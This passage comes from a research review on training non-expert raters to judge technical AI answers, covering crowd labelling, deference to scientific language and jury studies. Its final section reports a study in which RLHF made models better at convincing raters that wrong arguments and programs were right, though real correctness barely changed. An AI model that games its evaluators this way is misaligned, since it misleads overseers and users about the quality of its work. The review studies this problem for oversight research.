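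Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide a public collection of such material:

| Subject | Items the experts judged reliable | What the collection contains |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 222 | AI-written solutions, with experts' descriptions of real AI mistakes |
| Science | 382 | Correct solutions and flawed ones written by experts, based on GPQA |
| Mathematics | 190 | Correct and flawed AI-written solutions, set out in steps |
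| Programming | 1,266 | AI-written arguments for and against a program, with experts' comments |
| Surgery | 212 | AI-written solutions with a verdict on every sentence |
| Lojban, an invented language | 120 | As for surgery |
| US law | 40 | As for surgery |

The collection was built to test methods of supervising AI, but it also suits a tutorial or a calibration session. A trainer could ask raters to mark the sentence where a surgical answer goes wrong, then show them the sentence the experts marked. Asking only for "correct" or "flawed" would teach less, because people can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Some of the programming items contain arguments that classify a program correctly but misdescribe what is wrong with it. Human experts identified the problem with these arguments only 26% of the time.

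One expert may not be enough to prepare the items. On the adversarially selected medical questions, an individual clinician correctly described the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, while the best AI model tested did so in 80%. An AI system decided whether each description matched the experts' record, so its mistakes could shift the exact figures, but the gap is large. Recchia and colleagues used several clinicians to establish the correct judgements, and they marked only 222 of the 319 medical items as reliable. A developer who asked one doctor to prepare 20 gold items for a calibration session could teach that doctor's mistakes to every rater.

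The errors may also differ from those raters will meet. The medical mistakes came from AI models, but experts or models deliberately inserted many of the others, and current models may fail in different ways from the older ones used for the collection. Many items are also too hard for this purpose. A rater who doesn't know chemistry learns little from being told that step four of a graduate-level derivation is wrong. More useful items would contain mistakes that a non-expert could find with a little checking, such as a misquoted guideline or an incorrect sum.

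Because the items cover a range of subjects, a developer could test whether training in one subject carries over to another. The surgery and law items share a sentence-by-sentence format, so the developer could train non-experts on surgery and check whether they also find more errors in law without rejecting more correct sentences.

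## Volunteers trained to label medical research for a classifier

*Crowdsourcing in health evidence synthesis* (Noel-Storr, 2022) describes the large-scale use of practice items on Cochrane Crowd, a website where volunteers label medical research. The site belongs to Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question. About 90% of Cochrane's reviews use only randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to treatments by chance. Database searches for such trials also return many other studies, so the volunteers identify which are randomised trials.

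A volunteer reads a study's title and abstract and labels it as a randomised trial, rejects it, or marks it "unsure". Anyone can join after a tutorial of 10 to 20 interactive practice records. The tutorial has no pass mark, so it doesn't screen people out as the tests for many paid raters do. The site highlights more than 80 words and phrases that may indicate a study's design.

Several volunteers label each record without seeing one another's choices, and four matching labels in a row settle it. If they disagree, or if anyone is unsure, the record goes to a "resolver", an experienced volunteer who makes the final decision. Volunteers who have labelled 1,000 records with at least 90% accuracy on both trials and non-trials become "experts". Their labels count double, so two matching expert labels can settle a record.

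### How accurate the labels were

Noel-Storr and her colleagues compared the crowd's final labels with those of two experienced specialists, and a third specialist settled the specialists' disagreements.

| Source of records | Volunteers | Records | Trials recognised (sensitivity) | Other records rejected (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles and conference papers | 94 | 6,041 | 457 of 461 (99.1%) | 5,522 of 5,580 (99.0%) |
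| US trial registry | 179 | 11,040 | 5,596 of 5,613 (99.7%) | 5,350 of 5,427 (98.6%) |
| World Health Organization registry | 109 | 5,000 | 1,012 of 1,036 (97.7%) | 3,941 of 3,964 (99.4%) |

If labelling a record as a trial counts as accepting it, the first row gives a d′ of about 4.7 and a c close to zero. The crowd was extremely good at telling trials from other studies and had almost no bias towards accepting or rejecting. Easy records don't explain this, because filters remove the obvious trials and obvious non-trials from the journal records before volunteers see them, according to *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials*.

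Many of the volunteers knew something about research. Of the new members who answered background questions from March 2020 onward, 42% were students in a health-related field and 27% were completely new to health research. By January 2026 more than 39,000 people had joined, according to Noel-Storr (2026), and 46% had a postgraduate education. The volunteers were not experts on most of the diseases and drugs in the abstracts, but they may have known more about how studies work than a typical paid rater does.

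### Training and pooling

These figures describe the whole system, including the resolvers, who had to decide 15% to 20% of the records. The evaluation had no untrained group and no accuracy figures for individuals, so it can't show how much the tutorial helped. Noel-Storr thinks the rule requiring matching labels may matter most.

Pooling labels can remove most errors if volunteers make their errors independently. If each volunteer misses a trial 10% of the time, three volunteers all miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and four all miss it 0.01% of the time. A miss rate of 10% is realistic. In a randomised experiment on the same website, people working alone missed 13% of relevant studies, though their question was harder (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*).

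Pooling does nothing about errors that everyone makes. Suppose that one trial in ten has wording that misleads every volunteer, and that they recognise all the others. Each volunteer again misses 10%, but so does the group, however large it is:

| Cause of a 10% miss rate | One volunteer misses | Three all miss | Four all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Half slips, half misleading wording | 10% | 5% | 5% |
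| Misleading wording only | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The crowd's mistakes look more like the lower rows. Volunteers unanimously rejected three of the 461 trials among the journal records. If four volunteers each missed 10% of trials independently, we would expect all four to miss the same trial about 0.05 times. Two independent "experts" with the same miss rate would jointly miss about five trials, so the count alone doesn't prove that the errors were shared, but their content suggests it. One of the missed trials used a "random number table", a phrase that the site did not yet highlight. Several of the 58 false acceptances were studies that randomly *selected* participants rather than randomly *assigning* them to treatments. Most of the 24 trials missed in the World Health Organization registry had a display fault that hid the study design from everyone.

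Training can correct an error that raters share once somebody has noticed it, and Cochrane has since added the difference between selection and assignment to its guidance. Pooling raters' answers doesn't reveal such an error. If four non-experts all believed the fluent wrong answer about ibuprofen, their agreement would settle it as correct and no resolver would see it.

Results were worse when volunteers on the same website had a harder question and less practice. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review of a psychological treatment, the tutorial had only five practice records. Volunteers found 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%) and correctly rejected 96% of the ineligible ones. The reviewers blame the short tutorial and the unusually broad range of participants the review allowed. The reviewers also judged eligibility from the full articles, while the volunteers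 saw only abstracts. Harder questions don't always cause such a drop, since Noel-Storr reports that volunteers found 94% to 100% of the relevant studies for four reviews on COVID-19.

### From labels to a classifier

Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, used the volunteers' labels to train a program that recognises randomised trials. The crowd had labelled 20,454 of the 280,620 training records as trials. The program turns each record into a list of the words and short phrases it contains, then finds the boundary that best separates the trials from everything else. A new record's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away it is.

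The researchers then had to choose the score below which Cochrane could discard a record unread. They used 49,025 older records that another team had checked against the full articles, and set the cut-off to keep 99% of the trials. The program discarded 58% of the records, but only about one in 12 of those left for people to read was a trial. As a last test, the researchers ran the program on 44,007 studies that Cochrane reviews had already included. It kept 99.5% and lost 224, most of them old. People still read records with very short abstracts, because including them cut the share of studies kept to about 94%.

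In 2018 the program spared the volunteers from labelling 185,039 of 449,480 records. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* describes a newer program, trained on the same crowd's labels, that saves more work while still finding 99% of trials. However, the program removes the easy records on which beginners could have gained experience.

The crowd's labels were less accurate than Thomas and colleagues suggest. They report recall and precision above 99%, but only 457 of the 515 journal records that the crowd accepted as trials really were trials, a precision of 89%. At that rate, about 2,300 of the 20,454 records labeled as trials in the training set were not trials. This probably did little harm, because the aim was to lose as few trials as possible and volunteers could remove the extra records later.

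A reward model learns from raters much as Cochrane's classifier learned from volunteers, and it would learn their shared mistakes too. Cochrane guarded against this by setting the classifier's cut-off on labels that the volunteers had not produced. A developer who trains a reward model on non-experts' ratings could likewise test it on answers that specialists have marked. The test would reveal if the model preferred wrong answers whenever they used more technical language, before the developer trained a chatbot with it.

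### Why this judgement is teachable

An abstract generally says whether the researchers assigned people at random, and a volunteer can learn the common phrasings in a few minutes. Noel-Storr attributes much of the crowd's success to asking volunteers only this yes-or-no question, whereas a reviewer normally also has to judge the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes.

Gold items are also fairly easy to produce, since specialists can settle most cases by reading the abstract or, if necessary, the article. Volunteers can therefore get immediate feedback on practice records, which have a clear right answer. Feedback on live records is weaker because volunteers compare their labels with the crowd's final ones, and may learn the wrong answer if the crowd was wrong.

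Most importantly, volunteers never have to decide whether a study's claim is true. A trial counts whether or not the drug works. An abstract full of unfamiliar pharmacology may slow a volunteer down, but it gives no reason to answer "yes". The task avoids deference to claimed expertise without making volunteers less deferential, so they might still believe a chatbot that used the same technical terms to recommend a drug.

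### Teaching people while they label

Some projects continue training people while they label. Labelling alone may teach them something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes people who became faster and more confident as they labelled attempts at social influence, though they agreed only moderately with one another. *DEXA* (2020) describes a method in which non-experts mark the patients, treatments and outcomes in trial reports while seeing similar passages that experts have already marked. The method uses some of the experts' items as hidden tests, and its non-experts agreed closely with experts.

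A cheaper idea is to put the easy items first. Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021), in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, asked 40 volunteers without medical training to match tweets about Covid-19 to one of six misconceptions. The researchers made items harder by choosing wrong options that were closer in meaning to the right one. Everyone began with the same ten items, then did the same 50 in an order that depended on their group:

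| Order of the 50 items | Mean time per item | Median time per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 s | 18.2 s | 84.7% |
| Easy to hard, by how predictable a language model found the text | 23.2 s | 18.6 s | 83.6% |
| Easy to hard, by the time a program expected each volunteer to need | 26.4 s | 20.7 s | 83.6% |
| Easy to hard, by the difficulty the researchers had built in | 21.2 s | 18.0 s | 85.6% |

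Answers took significantly less time with the researchers' own order and the language model's order than with random order, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. The median time per answer was about the same in these two groups as in the random group, and the saving came from fewer very slow answers. The saving is less certain than the reported p-values imply, because the tests appear to have treated each group's 500 answers as independent when they came from only ten people. Ordering items may make the work less tiring, but this experiment found no evidence that it makes raters more accurate.

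Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LabelAId*, tried interrupting people when they were about to make a mistake. All 34 participants did a five-minute tutorial, then searched street images for features that matter to wheelchair users, such as curb ramps and broken surfaces. For half of them, an AI system estimated whether each new label was wrong, using clues such as whether the person had zoomed in and how far the label was from a junction. When a label seemed likely to be wrong, the system showed a tip and a prompt to reconsider. The person could then keep the label, remove it or look at examples of common mistakes.

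| | Without prompts (17 people) | With prompts (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1,347 | 1,318 |
| Wrong labels | 744 | 165 |
| Share correct | 64% | 89% |
| Wrong "curb ramp" labels | 487 | 23 |
| Average gain on a quiz | 1.35 points | 1.31 points |

Both groups covered the same routes and placed almost the same number of correct labels, so the prompts don't seem to have made people reluctant to label. The prompts reduced false acceptances, and 80% of the reduction came from curb ramps. People new to the task often mistake driveways for curb ramps, and one of the tips was to avoid this. The share of correct labels among the other types rose more modestly, from 78% to 86%.

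What people learned is less clear. The system gave only 172 prompts, but the group made 579 fewer mistakes, so people must have avoided many errors without being prompted at the time. One participant said that seeing the common mistakes had "totally shifted my perspective" on driveways. Yet the two groups improved equally on the quiz, which asked them to pick out correct examples of each feature. Eight of the 17 people with prompts felt watched, which may account for some of the effect.

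Only a little over a third of the system's warnings about obstacles and surface problems were justified, and people dismissed most of them (83% and 73%, respectively). Li and colleagues think it helped that people had to commit to a label before seeing the AI's opinion. A rater who can't judge the answer would have less basis for dismissing a bad warning.

For technical answers, a prompt like this would need to target a known mistake. If raters often accept claims about drug interactions without checking them, the rating screen could ask anyone who accepts such a claim whether they have opened the official leaflet. The developer would first have to find out which mistakes are common, which again requires expert-marked answers.

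### Which technical answers allow such checks

This approach works for a technical answer if a developer can turn part of it into a question with a visible answer. The examples below show where that is possible and what it leaves out.

| Subject | A check for briefly trained raters | A judgement for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Does the tablet's official leaflet warn against taking ibuprofen? | Is ibuprofen worth the risk for this patient? |
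| Law | Does the cited section exist and contain the quoted words? | How would a court apply it to these facts? |
| Programming | Does the program give the expected output for each test input? | Could an attacker misuse the program? |
| Mathematics | Do the proposed numbers satisfy the equation? | Does every step of a long proof follow? |

The first check would expose the wrong answer about ibuprofen even to a rater who knows no pharmacology. Such checks work best for citations, quotations, calculations and facts that an authoritative source states plainly, and badly when the answer depends on weighing several facts or when the sources disagree.

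Someone also has to choose the questions, which takes expertise unless an AI system can help split up the answer. To catch omissions, a specialist would need to list what a good answer must contain. Writing such a list is practical for thousands of answers about common drugs but not for a one-off legal question.

Small error rates also compound. If raters judge each of an answer's ten claims correctly 99% of the time, independently, they will get all ten right about 90% of the time. At 95% per claim, that falls to about 60%. Raters who get all ten right can still misjudge the whole answer, because it can draw a false conclusion from true claims.

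## Whether instruction reduces deference to experts and technical language

Cochrane's volunteers never had to decide whether a technical claim was true, so we can learn little about deference from their success. Some experiments in psychology and law measure deference directly. Researchers keep the content of an explanation or testimony the same, add or remove a sign of expertise, and record how much people's judgements change.

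If instruction reduced deference, an expert source or technical language would raise ratings less than before, and people would still rate good content above bad. Instruction that simply lowered every rating by the same amount would leave the effect of these signs of expertise unchanged.

### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of real psychology findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Each came with or without a statement about the brain that added nothing to the reasoning.

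One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The neuroscience versions added a claim that brain scans had traced the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. That claim doesn't explain why anyone would overestimate.

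The raters were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not the experts', and it lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations.

The students' results matter most for training. They rated explanations at the start and end of the semester, and the course did not measurably weaken the effect. With 22 students and no comparison group, the study could have missed a modest improvement. The course also taught neuroscience rather than how to recognise irrelevant statements about the brain. Still, the students learned far more about the subject in a semester than a rater could from a briefing.

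Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among participants with less expertise. By the published estimates, the effect disappeared between the level of a natural science degree and that of a neuroscience doctorate.

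Experts were not significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, and the gap did not reliably grow with expertise. Knowledge seems to have helped people resist the neuroscience but not notice circular explanations. However, the analysis included fewer than half of the planned 1,000 people, so it may have missed a real difference. Väth and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the gap was much larger, with experts rating good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

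Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild influence on laypeople.

### Why the neuroscience persuades

Whoever writes a briefing needs to know what sways raters in order to warn them about the right thing. In the 2008 experiment, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so length may have affected the ratings. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins varied length and neuroscience separately in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015). Extra length and neuroscience each raised ratings by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, while good explanations were rated 0.7 points higher than bad ones.

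The wording of the original experiment was another possible cause. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, point out that in the bad explanations, the added neuroscience separated "This happens because" from the restatement of the finding, which made the circularity harder to spot. They moved the neuroscience to the end, and it still raised ratings for both good and bad explanations. Adding a picture of a brain made no further difference. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, had likewise found little evidence that brain images have undue influence.

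Fernandez-Duque and colleagues then compared neuroscience with other irrelevant additions. The neuroscience persuaded students more than material from social science or from prestigious "hard" sciences did. They conclude that prestige is not the main cause, and that people believe the brain is the best explanation for anything the mind does. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins object that material from other sciences may have looked more obviously out of place in an explanation of psychology, which would have lowered its ratings.

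Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor's rival theory is that people like reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, they tested it on 259 people with 24 findings from six fields. Some participants read explanations that stayed within the field, and others read versions with irrelevant information from the next, more basic field. For example, one bad explanation of why male lizards bob their heads at other males ended with a remark about testosterone.

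The reductive versions averaged 1.26, against 1.04 for the non-reductive versions. Within individual fields, the difference was statistically significant only for psychology. It was marginal for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and in social science the non-reductive versions scored higher.

These results are some evidence against prestige as the cause. Participants considered neuroscience more rigorous and prestigious than biology, yet adding biology to neuroscience explanations still tended to raise ratings. But neither prestige nor a preference for more basic sciences explains the social science results, because adding psychology did not help there even though it is both more basic and more prestigious than social science.

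Technical vocabulary may matter less than expected. In another of the 2015 experiments, with 159 people, simple references to the brain had as much effect as neuroscience jargon. A briefing that warned raters about long words might therefore miss the problem. The wrong answer about ibuprofen would still offer a mechanism if it said in everyday language that the two drugs leave the body by separate routes. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people have been found to like in explanations, including extra causes and an empty label for the thing being explained.

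Telling people to judge the logic of explanations did not prevent the effect either. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, and later Hopkins and colleagues, told all participants that some explanations were more logically sound than others and asked them to judge how sound each one was. Because every participant received this instruction, neither study can show whether it slightly reduced the effect.

### Two ways to lose the distinction

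Väth and colleagues also report ratings from a lecture at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows them alongside the online workers in Hopkins and colleagues' experiment, who rated findings from all six fields on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Raters and version | Good explanation | Bad explanation | Gap |
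|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen students, plain | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| Göttingen students, with neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Online workers, plain | 1.71 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| Online workers, with a more basic science | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The irrelevant science narrowed the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations in both groups. The online workers rated bad explanations higher, and the students rated good ones lower. The students' lower ratings were partly justified, since experts also think the addition makes a good explanation worse. But a developer who checked only whether raters had stopped being impressed by scientific language would be pleased with the students and miss how poorly they separated good explanations from bad when the irrelevant science was present.

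After the ratings, the lecturer showed the students their own results and explained the effect, which is close to a tutorial with a single practice item. But the students did not rate anything afterwards, so nobody knows whether the explanation changed their judgement. The averages also varied so much between years that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings. A developer who tested a training programme on one group of 50 raters with one sample answer could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

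Technical language can still mislead people when they compare two explanations side by side. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins asked 255 people to choose between a good and a bad explanation. People generally chose the good one, except when the bad explanation contained neuroscience and the good one did not. A developer collecting comparisons for RLHF would face the same problem whenever a wrong answer contained more science than the right one.

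### An expert's credentials and language in court

Jurors have to judge technical claims by people who present themselves as experts. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of an invented trial. A worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. One scientist testified for him and another for his employer.

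The worker's expert had either prestigious degrees and 45 articles on cancer, or degrees from little-known institutions and far fewer articles. He testified either in plain language, saying that PCBs caused "liver disease" in animals, or in technical language, saying that they caused "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions equivalent in content. The employer's expert always had impressive credentials and always used technical language.

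| Worker's expert | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials, technical language | 91% | 95.9% |
| Modest credentials, technical language | 64% | 49.2% |
| Strong credentials, plain language | 64% | 52.8% |
| Modest credentials, plain language | 83% | 69.6% |

Cooper and colleagues found that an expert's credentials swayed jurors when the testimony was hard to follow. When it was easy to follow, the expert with modest credentials was slightly more persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers infer that jurors who could not assess the content relied on the expert's credentials instead.

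The difference in verdicts between the two technical groups, 91% and 64%, could easily be chance, because the groups had only 12 and 16 jurors. An exact test gives a p-value of about .18, not the .001 that Cooper and colleagues report. The estimates of probability show a clearer pattern, but the experiment was small and assigned its 19 viewing sessions, rather than individual jurors, to versions of the trial. It needs to be repeated with many more jurors.

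In a pilot with 20 people, the technical and plain versions were about equally persuasive. In the main experiment, people believed the technical version more than the plain one only when the expert had strong credentials. A chatbot's answer comes with no career history, so a rater who can't follow it may judge it by its length, layout or citations instead.

The result also suggests that, instead of training raters, a developer could show them a plain-language version of each answer alongside the technical one. This would help raters with words they don't know, but not with claims they can't check. Jurors who heard the plain testimony could understand that PCBs had caused liver cancer in rats, but they still couldn't tell whether the study behind that claim was sound.

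Jurors answered about seven of ten factual questions about the trial correctly, with no difference between the four versions, so remembering the testimony was not the difficulty. A quiz on the content of an answer would therefore be a poor test of whether a rater can judge that answer.

### Teaching jurors to weigh evidence

Cooper and colleagues did not instruct their jurors or vary whether the evidence was sound. An experiment must do both to show whether instruction improves jurors' judgement or only makes them more suspicious, and some later jury experiments did.

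*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* tests an instruction that the judge reads to the jury about what makes an eyewitness's identification more or less reliable. Participants watched a 30- to 40-minute video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. The researchers edited the video to make the identification strong or weak by several of the instruction's criteria, and the judge read either the new instruction or the standard one.

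The new instruction made jurors more sceptical without making them more sensitive to whether the identification was strong or weak. The reasonable-doubt instructions of the 1970s showed the same pattern, but this result is more discouraging because the judge had told jurors what to look for, and the two videos differed in just those respects. Eyewitnesses are not technical experts, but jurors assessing either have to apply general advice to a source they can't check directly.

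Opposing experts can have a similar effect. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, gave mock jurors a written trial transcript and varied the quality of the defence expert's research. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods. Reading the prosecution expert's testimony made jurors doubt expert testimony in general, but it did not make them better at noticing when the defence expert's research was flawed, even when the prosecution expert discussed its methods.

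Cross-examination has had better results in at least one experiment. *Individual versus group decision making* presented mock jurors with two experts whose research differed in quality. When the cross-examination exposed the flaws in the weaker research, jurors became more sensitive to the difference between the experts. It helped partly by making the jurors' deliberation more productive. The researchers think this may explain why some earlier experiments, in which jurors did not deliberate, found no benefit from cross-examination.

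The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws in evidence only some of the time. When cross-examination does help, it may be because the lawyer points out a specific flaw, while a judge's instruction leaves jurors to find one themselves. This helps jurors with one case but doesn't train them to find flaws, so they might miss a similar one in the next trial if no lawyer pointed it out.

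### Citations and length in AI answers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant to the answer and others random. People trusted answers more when citations were present, even random ones, although the citations did not make the text more accurate.

People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed irrelevant citations, but people who were already doubtful may also have been more likely to check. The study measured self-reported trust rather than judgments of whether answers were right, so d′ can't be calculated from it. The result does suggest that a tutorial could include a practice answer whose citation has nothing to do with its claim. Raters who accepted the answer would learn not to count a citation as support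 until someone has opened it.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more likely to be correct. This matches the effect of length in the neuroscience experiments.

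Steyvers and colleagues also changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Without any training, readers then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the new wording carried information about accuracy that the usual assertive style had hidden.

Neither experiment tried to teach people to ignore misleading signs. A direct test would give trained and untrained raters right and wrong answers in both plain and technical versions. Suppose untrained raters accept 50% of wrong answers in plain language and 65% in technical language. A general warning might cut these figures to 40% and 55%. Raters would then accept fewer wrong answers, but they would be just as deferential to technical language, because it would still add 15 percentage points.

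Training might instead bring both figures to 50%. The researchers would then also have to look at the right answers. If raters now accepted 75% of right answers in plain language but only 60% of those in technical language, the training would have replaced deference with a prejudice against specialists. A reward model built on their ratings could teach a chatbot to avoid correct technical terms.

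### What a non-expert can check about an expert

Most non-experts would have very little basis for judging technical claims if they ignored every sign of expertise. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a claim esoteric if the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument consists of such claims, and the novice also struggles to judge how well they support the conclusion.

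A novice may not know the words in a claim, or may understand the claim and still be unable to check it. Most people can understand "The two drugs leave the body by separate routes" but cannot check it, and understanding such a claim can easily feel like having checked it.

Goldman argues that a novice can have good reasons to trust an expert without sharing the expert's reasons for the conclusion. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' assessments, interests and biases, and track records.

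If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more, even if a novice can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman thinks quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. They are an even weaker sign from a chatbot, which can produce fluent text whether or not it has the facts right.

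Agreement counts only if it is at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which gives the weight of a piece of evidence as a ratio. The ratio compares how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. When sources X and Y both endorse a claim, the combined ratio is:

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)]

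If Y follows X equally often whether the claim is true or false, the second part equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose a rater thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and a chatbot endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its endorsement has a ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 75%. Endorsement from a second, independent chatbot with the same record raises it to 90%, while endorsement from one that always repeats the first leaves it at 75%. If the second chatbot endorses 95% of the true claims that the first endorsed and 80% of the false ones, its endorsement raises the probability only to about 78%.

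Chatbots trained on much of the same text may not give independent answers, so a rater who asks three of them about ibuprofen has not necessarily received three independent opinions.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general principle and argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Agreement between a leader and followers can be informative if, for instance, the followers chose their leader because of a good record. But the novice still needs some reason to think they chose well.

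Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Someone who knows nothing about cancer can still use the source of funding to decide which report deserves more caution.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of all. A novice can't judge today whether an astronomer is right about an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place then will be able to see whether it happens. If an expert's earlier predictions have repeatedly come true, a novice has grounds to trust the next one. An AI system can build a similar record by writing programs that run correctly or making forecasts that come true.

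| Goldman's sign | What an AI answer may offer a rater | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Reasons for the conclusion | Usually no informed opponent replies |
| Agreement | Other chatbots, repeated answers, outside sources | Chatbots may share the same mistake |
| Credentials | The model's test scores, the standing of cited sources | A respected source may not support the claim |
| Interests | The developer's identity, if the rater knows it | The same for all of a model's answers |
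| Track record | Past accuracy on similar questions | Does not show which of today's answers is wrong |

Goldman's novice has to choose between two people, who may differ on all of these signs, whereas a rater often compares two answers from the same model. The developer's interests, the model's test scores and its overall record are then the same for both answers. These signs can help the rater judge how readily to accept the model's answers, but they can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because they don't vary with whether an answer is correct.

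Training would do better to focus on signs that can differ between answers. A model may have a worse record on children's doses than on adults'. One answer's citation may support its claim while the other's does not. Raters also need some knowledge to use these signs, since they have to recognise an official source and understand what it covers.

Raters can also ask a chatbot the same question several times, though this is more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming that a claim is true. A rater who asks for the same dose five times and gets three different figures knows that at least two of the answers are wrong. If all five figures match, the chatbot may still be repeating the same mistake.

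## Raters judging a model trained to win their approval

In the experiments so far, the answers stayed the same regardless of how people judged them. In RLHF, ratings shape the next version of the chatbot, and mistakes that raters accept are more likely to remain than mistakes they catch. Lessons that help raters judge the current version may therefore help them less with the next.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. They chose two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently of the raters.

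### The tasks and the raters

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, picked one of two possible answers and wrote an argument for it. The rater saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full.

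In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The rater had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on their own test inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers then dropped ten people whose accuracy was very low, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. For programming, they hired 20 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, who judged ten practice programs each. The researchers removed those who had cheated or been careless, which left ten. The practice familiarised people with the interface and screened them, so it was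 not clearly a tutorial.

Raters had a financial incentive to try hard. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50, and a correct, fully confident verdict on a program paid $9.

The term "non-expert" only partly fits these raters. The students could program, and the readers needed time more than specialist knowledge. Both groups had also passed a screening that removed the most deferential people, so they should have been harder to fool than typical raters.

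### A reward that imitated the raters

The researchers trained small models of seven billion parameters on rewards meant to reproduce human judgement, including its faults. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

The programming reward came from tests rather than ratings. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

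Raters then judged the work of the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were seeing.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real correctness | Barely changed | Barely changed | Barely changed |
| Outputs raters approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
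| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

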